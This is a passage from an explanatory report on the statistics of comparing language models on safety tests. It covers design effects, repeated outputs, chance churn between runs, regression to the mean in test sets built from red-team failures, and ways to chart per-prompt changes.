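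It can also be larger if one model's advantage is concentrated in certain topics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance and therefore the number of items needed. The design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The paper grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, into 14 subjects and compared nine pairs of closely ranked models. The median design effect for the paired differences was 1.88, but it was 31.5 for one pair because the gap between those models came mainly from particular subjects. A safety method aimed at one kind of harm could easily produce the same pattern. The paper's estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 14 groups.

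Adding more versions of the same requests does little to make the average change more precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each problem template. The model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each draw had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten problems from each of ten templates. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

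Clustered methods also become unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that ignored the clustering. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation within groups from earlier results instead. That suits a developer who has run the same safety test on several previous models, although the correlation varies between models.

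Repeated outputs for one prompt also form a cluster. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses as if they were independent, although they came from only 350 prompts. The researchers later found a design effect of 5.15, which meant the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main result had the same direction in a corrected analysis.

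### Averaging several answers per prompt

Averaging each model's outputs for an item avoids that mistake and makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on where the noise comes from.

Wang separates two sources. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because the gap between the models differs from one question to another. Prediction noise comes from the models giving different answers to the same question. If each model gives K answers per item, the standard error of the average change is

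SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance/K)/N]

Repeated answers reduce only the second term. If every prompt's true unsafe rate in the running example falls from 0.20 to 0.14, the safety method has the same effect on every prompt and there is no data noise. Collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one then reduces the standard error from 3.7 points to 1.2. If instead each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and the method changes that answer from unsafe to safe on 12 of the 200 prompts, all the noise is data noise. The standard error then stays at 1.7 points however often the developer repeats the test.

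Wang found that real paired comparisons are usually closer to the first extreme, with prediction noise typically larger than data noise. The same questions tend to be difficult for similar models, so pairing removes much of the data noise but does not reduce the prediction noise.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs on 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. It rose to 3.5 after he averaged the results of five consecutive saved versions of each model.

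There are exceptions. On one coding test, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's results also cover only tests of correctness and are not adjusted for clustering. Safety tests may differ, since a model that almost always refuses a request has little prediction noise on that item.

A developer can use Miller's sample-size formula to judge whether repeats are worthwhile. In his example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (With the corrected variance, the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.) But if the developer can generate 2,000 outputs per model, one output on each of 2,000 independent prompts estimates the average change at least as precisely as ten outputs on each of 200,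 because new prompts reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce or when the developer wants to know the unsafe rate of individual prompts.

Sometimes the developer cares only about the prompts in the test, such as a fixed list of requests that the model must refuse before release. The average change then doesn't need to generalize to a wider population of prompts, so only prediction noise affects its precision.

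### The dispute over small test sets

The step from a standard error to a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Miller considers the theorem sufficient for any evaluation with a large number of questions. Wang applies it to tests with more than about 100 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that researchers should use other methods when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

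They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow on small tests, as were bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items at random and recalculating the average thousands of times. Chandrahas's library reports a bootstrap interval with each of its paired tests.

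Unsafe outputs are often rare, which makes the problem worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The normal approximation gives 0.03% to 2.4%, which is too low at both ends.

A paired comparison can also understate uncertainty when few items change. If none of 200 prompts changes, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the safety method has no effect. Resampling the 200 prompts gives the same result. Yet if the true churn were 1.5%, a test of 200 independent prompts would still show no changes about one time in twenty.

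For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with assumptions about the plausible values and updates them using the results. The method initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each model, and assumes that the two models' results on the same question are probably positively correlated. A program draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation, then weights each combination by how probable it makes the four observed counts (both models right, both wrong, only the old one right, and only the new one right). The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two success rates. The same draws give the probability that the new model is better, which a confidence interval can't provide. Applying a Bayesian method to each model separately is simpler, but loses the benefit of pairing.

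The main simulations generate success rates from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumes, which could favour that method. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the paired simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still did at least as well as the normal ones as the number of questions grew. The two methods performed similarly when the models were equally good, but the Bayesian intervals were more reliable when the models differed substantially.

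Bowyer and colleagues argue that no fixed number of items makes the normal approximation safe. In a paired safety test, the number of changed items is a better guide than the total, because unchanged items contribute almost nothing to the variance. The normal interval is a reasonable approximation when 40 of 200 items change, but when only five change, a developer should use an exact or Bayesian method, even if the test contains thousands of items.

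No confidence interval for the average change shows how the change is spread across prompts. Suppose the developer expands the test to 20,000 independent prompts, of which 13% are fixed and 7% newly fail, the same proportions as 26 and 14 out of 200. The standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the 95% interval narrows to between 5.4 and 6.6 points. The average has now improved beyond reasonable doubt, even though 1,400 prompts have gone from a safe output to an unsafe one.

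## How many items change by chance

A model's outputs vary from run to run, so some items would change between passing and failing even if the developer ran the old model twice. The developer needs to know how many items would have changed without the safety method before attributing new failures or fixes to it.

### Running the same model twice

Suppose a model gives an unsafe output to a certain prompt with probability p, and the developer runs it twice on that prompt. The result can go from unsafe to safe, with probability p(1 − p), or from safe to unsafe, with the same probability. Adding the two gives

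chance of a change = 2p(1 − p)

A prompt's result can't change by chance if the model always fails it or never fails it. The chance of a change is 48% for a prompt with an unsafe rate of 0.4 and peaks at 50% for a rate of 0.5.

In the running example, the old model is unsafe on 20% of 200 prompts. That rate doesn't determine how many results would change in a second run, because the failures could be spread across the prompts in different ways.

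| Old model's failures | Average unsafe rate | Expected changes between two runs | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts always unsafe, 160 never | 20% | 40 × 0 = 0 | 0% |
| 100 prompts unsafe 40% of the time, 100 never | 20% | 100 × 0.48 = 48 | 24% |
| 200 prompts unsafe 20% of the time | 20% | 200 × 0.32 = 64 | 32% |

If an unchanged model is run twice on 100 prompts, each with an unsafe rate of 0.40, about 24 items will look fixed and about 24 will look newly failing. That is about 48 changes, more than the 40 in the earlier case, where 26 items were fixed and 14 newly failed. A safety method could produce roughly that earlier result without making any prompt worse. If it lowered the unsafe rate of each prompt from 0.40 to 0.28, on average about 29 prompts would be fixed (100 × 0.40 × 0.72) and 17 would newly fail (100 × 0.60 × 0.28).

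A churn figure therefore means little unless the developer also compares the old model with itself. To do this, the developer runs the old model a second time on every prompt, with the same settings and judge, and compares the two runs item by item. Any change between them is due to chance.

Subtracting this churn from the churn between the old and new models doesn't give the number of items that the method affected. Suppose the new model never fails, even on the 100 prompts where the old model's failure rate was 0.4. The comparison then shows about 40 fixed items and no newly failing ones. Churn is 20%, which is lower than the 24% between two runs of the old model.

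The newly failing items are more informative. An item newly fails with probability (1 − o)n, where o and n are its unsafe rates under the old and new models. The probability is (1 − o)o between two runs of the old model. If no prompt got worse, n is at most o for every prompt, so on average the new model can't have more newly failing items than a second run of the old model. Any excess is a lower bound on the number of prompts that really got worse. If 35 items newly failed with the new model and 24 with the old model's second run, the developer would estimate that at least 11 prompts got worse. But each count would typically vary by four or five from run to run, so the developer would want more runs before relying on that estimate.

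A developer who has ten outputs per prompt from the old model can estimate its chance churn without a new run, by counting the pairs of outputs for each prompt in which one is safe and the other unsafe. If four of a prompt's ten outputs are unsafe, 4 × 6 = 24 of the 45 possible pairs, or 53%, differ. Averaging this share over all prompts gives the expected churn between two single runs. This estimate doesn't include differences between sessions, such as a change in the provider's software.

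### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often refusals change by chance. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests without jailbreak wording. Each model responded to every request five times at each of four temperatures, using five random seeds (starting values for the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses at a given temperature did not all receive the same grade.

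| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

(Larsen's headline range of 18% to 28% is higher because it pools all 20 responses to each request, so it also includes the effect of changing the temperature.)

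A disagreement is more likely among five responses than between two, so these figures are higher than the churn between two runs. If one grade differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split gives 6 of 10. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, on average 92.6% of a request's five responses received the most common grade. Together with the 23.6% in the table, this implies that two single runs would differ on 12% to 14% of requests.

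Even fewer items would change by chance with only two grades, safe and unsafe. With three grades, an average of 24.9% of requests across the four models had mixed grades among their 20 responses. That share fell to 17.8% when partial help counted as unsafe and to 11.4% when it counted as safe.

Larsen also checked how often the grade of a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority grade of five, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. The two agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using three responses instead of one raised agreement at 1.0 to 94.8%. These percentages are probably slightly too high, because the single response was one of the five.

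The unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a grade, were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, they made up 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A safety test with many borderline requests will therefore have much more chance churn than one with requests the model firmly refuses. All four models are small, and larger ones may be more stable.

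### Changes at temperature zero

Larsen's models sometimes gave different responses to the same request even at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The likely cause is small rounding differences when a graphics processor handles many requests in one batch. The judge also sometimes graded identical responses differently. Qwen 2.5 received mixed grades on 81 requests at temperature zero, and on nine of those its five responses were identical.

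In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the batching explanation with maths problems. They ran the model Qwen3-8B twice at temperature zero on the same 200 problems, without training it in between. Six answers went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, so 7.5% of the results changed. Anyone who thought the second run came from a trained model would have concluded that training spoiled more answers than it corrected.

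In a separate test, 16 of the 200 results changed when the researchers sent up to 64 requests at once, but only four changed when they sent one at a time, so batching causes most but not all of these changes. Drawing many answers per problem reduced the changes much more. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as changed only if its success rate moved clearly across 50%, one of the 200 changed.

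Measuring chance changes also made real ones easier to recognise. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, two training methods each turned between 88 and 106 solved problems into unsolved ones. Comparing the unchanged model with itself, using the same design, showed eight such changes.

A developer can also use unchanged data to check an automatic release test. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined how often such a test would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. A version that treated every conversation turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits tested, because turns from one user are related and a few heavy users can shift a rate.

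### Estimating how many items really got worse

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, developed a method for separating real losses from chance ones. They studied BERT, a family of language models that predates today's chatbots, on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In a simple comparison, the "Large" version did better than the "Base" version on 7% of items and worse on 4.5%. But two copies of Base that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning gave different predictions on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

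To find out how many items really got worse between the smallest version, "Mini", and Large, they proceeded as follows.

1. They trained ten copies of each version from scratch with different seeds. They fine-tuned each copy five times and combined the five results into one prediction per item, which left ten independent predictions for each version.
2. For each item, they subtracted the share of Mini copies that were right from the share of Large copies that were right. On 4.22% of items, Large was worse by at least 0.4.
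3. They then mixed the versions. Group A had five Mini and five Large copies, and group B had the other five of each. Since both groups had the same make-up, any difference between them came from chance.
4. On 0.35% of items, group A was worse than group B by at least 0.4.
5. Subtracting gives 4.22% − 0.35% = 3.87%, so Large was really worse than Mini on at least about 4% of items.

The subtraction works because the mixed groups produce, on average, at least as many false losses as the real comparison. If Large is at least as good as Mini on an item, a big apparent loss there is bad luck, and the mixed groups are at least as likely to show one as the real comparison is. Any losses beyond the number in the mixed groups must therefore come from items that really got worse.

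The bound holds for any threshold, and Zhong and colleagues used the one that gave the highest figure. They estimate that this choice inflates the bound by at most a tenth. Large's average accuracy was 10 points higher than Mini's, but Large had real losses on at least one item in 25.

Treating all 50 fine-tuned models of each version as independent raised the bound to 6%. But models fine-tuned from the same copy share its weaknesses, which can make a loss that happened by chance look too consistent to be due to chance, so 4% is the safer figure.

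Errors in the test's official answers also caused some losses. The first author read a sample of the items on which Large was worse by at least 0.9, mixed with other items, without knowing which were which. The official answer was clearly correct for 66% of the items that got worse, compared with 86% of the others. After allowing for these errors, the researchers still found more losses than chance would produce, but no obvious pattern among them.

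The method also works for a safety test with repeated outputs. Suppose a developer draws ten outputs per prompt from each model, and the unsafe rate rises by at least 0.4 on 17 of the 200 prompts. The developer then forms two mixed groups for each prompt, each with five old and five new outputs, and counts the prompts on which the first group's unsafe rate is higher by at least 0.4. If there are five such prompts, then at least about 12 prompts (17 minus 5) really got worse. Five is realistic because about that many of 100 unchanged prompts with an unsafe rate of 0.4 would appear to get worse by chance.

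### Testing items one at a time

The mixed-group method estimates how many prompts got worse but doesn't identify them. To identify them, the developer can test each prompt separately. Fisher's exact test uses the number of unsafe outputs from each model to calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same unsafe rate. But 200 tests at the 0.05 level could produce up to ten false alarms on average, even if the safety method changed nothing.

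False-discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among the prompts the developer flags. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 prompts and a limit of 10%, the developer finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no higher than 0.10 × k/200, and flags the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

This makes it hard to detect a single bad prompt. If only one prompt stands out, its p-value has to be 0.0005 or lower. With ten outputs from each model, a rise from zero unsafe outputs to eight meets that threshold (one-sided p = 0.0004), but a rise from one to nine narrowly misses it (p = 0.00055).

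Zhong and colleagues compared item-by-item tests with mixed groups on their own data, using the false-discovery limit that most favoured the tests. With ten copies of each version, the tests established real losses from Mini to Large on 1.9% of items, while the mixed groups gave a bound of 4.0%. With two copies of each, the tests found no losses, because the smallest p-value Fisher's test can give is 1/6, but the mixed groups still gave a bound of 1.9%.

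Item-by-item tests need many outputs per prompt, and a developer can get more of them for the old model by reusing earlier runs. Xu and colleagues combined eleven evaluations of their unchanged model into one baseline with 1,408 answers per problem, and tested each new result against it with false-discovery control. To check the procedure, they applied it to held-out runs of the unchanged model, and it flagged nothing. Cacioli uses another item-by-item method, the reliable change index, which sets a threshold based on measurement error.

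Ranking two safety methods by their number of flagged prompts is unfair. When many prompts show strong effects, k is larger and the cutoff is less strict, so a method with many real effects will also have weaker ones flagged.

### Random variation in training

Running the old model twice repeats the sampling of outputs but not the training. That's enough to measure how many items change by chance if the safety method is a system prompt. If the method is further training, a second training run on the same data would produce a model that fails on somewhat different prompts, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples.

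Average accuracy can hide this variation because it barely changes. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, two fine-tunings of the same model differed on 7% to 9% of items, while the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Larger models varied slightly more between fine-tunings than smaller ones. The ResNet image classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained twice also differed on individual images while their average accuracy barely changed.

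*Phantom Gains* found that, for one training method, the number of problems lost per problem gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the seed. From a single run, the method could appear to gain almost twice as many problems as it lost, or to lose about 50% more than it gained. Xu and colleagues recommend using at least three seeds.

How much chance changes matter depends on what the developer wants to know. Before releasing a model, the developer needs to find the prompts it fails. If it fails one of them nine times out of ten, users are at risk even if the failure came from an unlucky training run. But to claim that the method itself makes models worse on some kind of prompt, the developer has to train several models with it and compare each with the old one. The number of items whose results differ between the new models shows how much of the change from the old model comes from randomness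 in training and sampling.

### Prompts selected because the old model failed them

Chance changes cause the most trouble when a developer uses the old model's results to choose the test prompts. Suppose the developer runs the old model once on 1,000 prompts, each with a 20% chance of producing an unsafe output, and keeps the 200 or so that produced one. If the developer runs the same model on those prompts again, about 40 will produce an unsafe output, so the measured unsafe rate will fall from 100% to about 20% although the model hasn't changed.

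Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The developer kept only the prompts the model happened to fail on, and some of those would pass on a second run even if the model hadn't changed. McNemar's test doesn't detect the problem. Every prompt in the set started out unsafe, so no item could newly fail, and 160 fixed items with no newly failing ones produce an extremely small p-value.

The size of the fall depends on how consistent the failures are. If m is the average unsafe rate of all the candidate prompts and Var(p) is the variance of their individual rates, then

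expected unsafe rate on the second run = m + Var(p)/m

If all 1,000 prompts have a failure rate of 0.2, the variance between prompts is zero, and on average 20% of the prompts that failed in the first run fail again in the second. If 500 prompts have a failure rate of 0.4 and the rest have a rate of zero, an average of 40% fail again. If 200 prompts always fail and the others never do, all 200 fail again, so no prompt falsely appears to improve.

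The same thing can happen when a developer selects prompts after a test. If the old model has a 0.4 chance of failing on each of 100 prompts and no chance of failing on another 100, it will fail on about 40 of the 200. A second run of the same model would be safe on about 24 of those 40, so a developer could report that 60% of the old model's failures had been fixed. The second run would also fail on about 24 of the other 160 prompts, but the developer would miss these by checking only the 40 earlier failures.

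Cacioli saw a related pattern when comparing exam results. Questions on which the old model had low accuracy mostly improved, while those with high accuracy mostly got worse. This is partly because a score near zero has little room to fall and a score near 100% has little room to rise. But regression to the mean didn't account for all of the changes. More questions improved than chance alone would produce. The subjects that got worse also differed between model families, which regression to the mean gives no reason to expect. Llama got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen did the reverse.

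If a developer lists the prompts that the old model never failed and counts those that the new model fails at least once, some of the losses will be false in the same way. Xu and colleagues measured the equivalent false gains in maths. Their unchanged model had failed to solve 25 problems in 128 attempts each, but solved seven of them in another 128 attempts each. It solved each of the seven only once, so requiring two correct answers seemed to remove the false gains. Across 110 comparisons between runs of the unchanged model, however, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of such problems as gains. A single comparison of the old model with itself can therefore make a rule look more reliable than it is.

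### Test sets built from earlier failures

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, produces this kind of selection. People or attack programs try many prompts and keep the ones that work. A developer who builds a test set from these prompts has chosen its items based on the old model's outputs.

OpenAI built several of its test sets around earlier models' failures. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI based its main set of difficult conversations on cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Another test, of factual accuracy, uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated prompts using attack programs instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it calls those models' lower refusal rates on these prompts "expected".

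The GPT-5.5 card gives scores for four successive models on nine categories of difficult conversation. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of acceptable responses rose in eight categories and stayed at 100% in the ninth. If many of the conversations were chosen because GPT-5.1 had failed them, that selection would explain part of the rise. It wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six categories, although OpenAI found most of those declines not statistically significant.

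Developers have good reason to build tests this way, because failures are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses in typical conversations would potentially violate its harassment policy. Finding 100 such responses would take roughly 180,000 randomly chosen conversations.

A test built from failures may not predict how a new model behaves in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's difficult conversations with a random sample of real ones. They looked at 13 cases where the rate of an unwanted behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The difficult conversations predicted the direction correctly in seven cases, about as well as a coin toss, and the random sample did so in twelve. In a post about this research, OpenAI lists selection bias among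 the weaknesses of traditional evaluations, because they favour situations where problems have already occurred. Thirteen is a small number of cases, and the comparison doesn't separate regression to the mean from the other ways difficult conversations are unusual.

### Getting a fair comparison from a selected set

A developer can remove regression to the mean by discarding the outputs used to select the prompts and drawing new ones from the old model. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the old model would then have an unsafe rate of about 20% on the 200 selected prompts. If the new model's rate is 14%, the method has reduced the unsafe rate by about 6 points, rather than the 86 points calculated from the original outputs. OpenAI appears to do this, since its system cards report scores for the latest versions of earlier models.

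If the developer already has several outputs per prompt, it can use some to select prompts and the rest to measure the unsafe rate. Suppose there are ten outputs for each of the 1,000 prompts, and the developer keeps the prompts with at least three unsafe outputs among the first five. About 58 prompts qualify by chance, with an average unsafe rate of 62% on those five outputs. On the other five, which were not used for selection, the rate is about 20%. The developer can then swap the two halves and average the results, so that both halves are used for measurement.

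A third way is to keep the original outputs but add an untreated rerun, in which the old model repeats the whole test alongside the new one. The improvement in the rerun measures what would have happened without the safety method. The rerun can also reveal differences between the original conditions and the test. Williams and colleagues regenerated GPT-5.4's responses to its own conversations and compared the rates of problems in the new and original responses. The rates differed greatly for some types of behaviour, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one. Without the rerun, a developer could have mistaken those differences for effects of a new model.

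The most useful design for a selected set is therefore two fresh runs of the old model and one of the new. Comparing the old model's two runs shows how many items change by chance, and comparing one of them with the new model's run shows the effect of the method. This takes three runs instead of the two needed to run each model once.

None of these remedies helps when the old model fails the same prompts every time. Suppose the old and new models each always fail 200 of the 1,000 prompts, and the two sets are unrelated. The models are equally safe, but the new model looks safer on the 200 prompts that the old model fails, because it fails only about 40 of them. Sampling new outputs from the old model doesn't change this, since it fails all 200 again. The old model would look safer by the same margin if the comparison used the 200 prompts that the new model fails.

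A newly trained model usually has some weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, and a test set collected from the predecessor exposes few of them. To find them, the developer has to either search both models equally hard for failures and run both on the combined set, or choose the prompts without looking at either model's outputs. OpenAI took a partial step for GPT-6 Astra by generating half of its jailbreak prompts with an attack program it had not used to produce training data. This tests whether the new model's resistance extends beyond the attacks it saw in training, but the prompts still targeted earlier models.

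## The spread of per-item differences

The spread of the per-item differences shows whether the safety method affected all prompts similarly. In the 200-prompt example, an even gain, a concentrated gain and a mixed result all have an average change of 6 points, but they look very different on a chart.

### Three ways to draw the differences

A histogram shows how many prompts have each difference. If the developer knew every prompt's true unsafe rates, the even gain would be a single bar of 200 prompts at +0.06. The concentrated gain would have a bar of 185 prompts at zero and one of 15 at +0.8. The mixed result would have three bars, with 30 prompts at +0.8, 155 at zero and 15 at −0.8. With ten outputs per prompt, the bars should be centred on multiples of 0.1, because a wider bar covering 0 to 0.2 would group unchanged prompts with slightly improved ones.

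A cumulative curve shows the differences without bars. Its height at any value is the share of prompts whose difference is at or below that value, so its height just left of zero is the share of prompts that got worse. For the even gain, the curve jumps from 0% to 100% at +0.06. For the concentrated gain, it jumps to 92.5% at zero and to 100% at +0.8. For the mixed result, it jumps to 7.5% at −0.8, to 85% at zero and to 100% at +0.8. Several curves fit on one chart, which helps a developer choose between safety methods.

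A waterfall plot has one bar per prompt, sorted from the largest gain to the largest loss. The even gain gives 200 low bars of equal height. The concentrated gain gives 15 tall bars followed by a flat line. In the mixed result, 30 bars point up, 155 are flat and 15 point down. The developer can label each bar with its prompt, so this is the best of the three charts for choosing which outputs to read.

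These shapes blur when each rate is estimated from a limited number of outputs. Suppose every prompt's true unsafe rate fell from 0.20 to 0.14 and the developer estimates each rate from ten outputs. On average, about 104 prompts will appear to improve, 45 will show no change and 50 will appear to get worse. The waterfall will slope from about +0.5 at one end to −0.4 at the other. A reader could easily mistake this uniform improvement for a mixed result.

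### Separating real spread from noise

The observed spread combines real differences between prompts, which Wang calls data noise, with prediction noise from the random outputs. The developer can estimate the prediction noise and subtract it.

If a prompt's true unsafe rate is p, a rate measured from K independent outputs has variance p(1 − p)/K. The developer doesn't know p, but the measured rate oᵢ provides an estimate of this variance, oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)/(K − 1). The division is by K − 1 because oᵢ(1 − oᵢ) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p). The same formula applies to the new model's rate nᵢ, so

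variance of true effects ≈ Var(d) − mean of oᵢ(1 − oᵢ)/(K − 1) − mean of nᵢ(1 − nᵢ)/(K − 1)

The formula can't be used with one output per prompt, because K − 1 is then zero. A developer who wants to measure the real spread needs at least two outputs per prompt from each model.

Here is an example with five prompts and ten outputs from each model.

| Prompt | Old unsafe rate | New unsafe rate | Difference | Old model's noise | New model's noise |
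|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.26 | +0.2 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The variance of the five differences is 0.125. Subtracting 0.018 twice leaves about 0.089, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.30. Most of the observed spread is real, and most of it comes from prompt A.

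If prompt A had gone from 0.5 to 0.3 instead, the variance of the differences would be 0.017 and the noise 0.042, giving an estimate of −0.025. The estimate can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because the observed variance comes out low in some samples. The developer should report that the test detected no real spread, which is weaker than showing that the method affects every prompt equally. Resampling the prompts many times and repeating the calculation gives a range of plausible values. A developer who averages the estimate over several test sets should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

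A clearly negative estimate from a large test suggests that an assumption is wrong. For example, if the developer used the same random seeds for both models, the models' outputs may vary together. The difference between them is then less noisy than it would be if they varied independently, so the formula subtracts too much noise.

The table below gives the expected variances for the running example with ten outputs per prompt, assuming that all the prompts the method doesn't affect have the same unsafe rate.

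| Pattern | Observed variance | Noise | True variance | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gain | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated gain | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| Mixed result | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.140 | 0.37 |

The true variance can also show that some prompts got worse. If none did, every true difference would lie between 0 and 1, so its square would be no larger than itself. The average square would then be at most the average change of 0.06, and the variance at most 0.06 − 0.06², or 0.056. The mixed result's variance of 0.140 is far above this limit, so some prompts must have got worse. A variance below the limit doesn't rule out that some prompts got worse.

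### How much of the gain comes from a few prompts

To see how much of the gain depends on a few prompts, a developer can calculate the share of the total gain that comes from the 5% or 10% of prompts that improved most, and the average change after removing those prompts. A standard deviation doesn't show this dependence.

| Pattern | Share from the top 5% (10 prompts) | Share from the top 10% (20 prompts) | Average change without the top 10% |
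|---|---|---|---|
| Even gain | 5% | 10% | 6 points |
| Concentrated gain | 67% | 100% | 0 points |
| Mixed result | 67% | 133% | −2.2 points |

A share can exceed 100% because the total gain is net of losses. In the mixed result, the top 20 prompts improve by 16 in total, but losses elsewhere reduce the net gain to 12. If the net gain is close to zero, the share becomes very large and means little, so the average change without the top prompts is safer to report. It also helps to report more than one cutoff, because the concentrated and mixed patterns look the same at the top 5% and differ only at the top 10%.

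These figures use the true differences. Measured differences make the gain look more concentrated than it is, because sorting by them tends to put the prompts with the luckiest outputs at the top. In the even-gain case with ten outputs per prompt, the 20 prompts with the largest measured improvements would average about +0.35 and account for roughly 7 of the net gain of 12. The developer would report that 10% of the prompts produced almost 60% of the gain, when their true share is 10%. Removing them would appear to cut the average change from 6 points to less than 3.

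Splitting the outputs corrects this, as it does for prompts selected for failure. The developer ranks the prompts using five outputs from each model and measures the gain on the other five. If the gain is even, the 20 top-ranked prompts would improve by 0.06 each on average, like all the others, and account for 10% of the gain. If the gain is concentrated, the 15 affected prompts are easy to recognise even from five outputs, and the top 20 would still account for about 95% of the gain. The developer can repeat the calculation with many random splits and average the results, so the answer doesn't depend on one arbitrary split.

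The corrected share is usually a little too low. Ranking the prompts using five outputs is less accurate than using ten, so some of the prompts that truly improved most are left out of the top group. On average, the true share lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

### A waterfall with one bar per model

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) includes before-and-after waterfall plots for a safety patch, but each bar represents a whole model. The patch is for public models that others have fine-tuned, for example to write code, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Han and Takahashi compare the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction that separates the two. They convert this direction into a small change to the weights and apply it to other models from the same family. Each model gets four scores, with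 and without the patch, for resisting harmful requests, resisting cyber misuse, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

Across eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family, the average of the four scores rose by 2.3 points. The changes for each model were +6.5, +6.1, +5.7, +4.1, +1.1, −1.1, −1.8 and −2.0. The three largest gains make up 18.3 of the net 18.6 points, so the other five models gained almost nothing on average, and three of them got worse.

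The individual bars show that Vikhr-Instruct, one of the models that got worse, lost most on answering harmless requests, where its score fell by 4.8 points. Han and Takahashi had calculated the direction using harmless prompts from tests of needless refusal and general ability. When they used ordinary instructions instead, the model's overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5.

Small bars in this chart are weak evidence. The three language models that acted as judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of responses, and for the smaller models, relying on a single judge could turn the average safety gain into a loss. Each bar is also an average over thousands of prompts.

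### Steering vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

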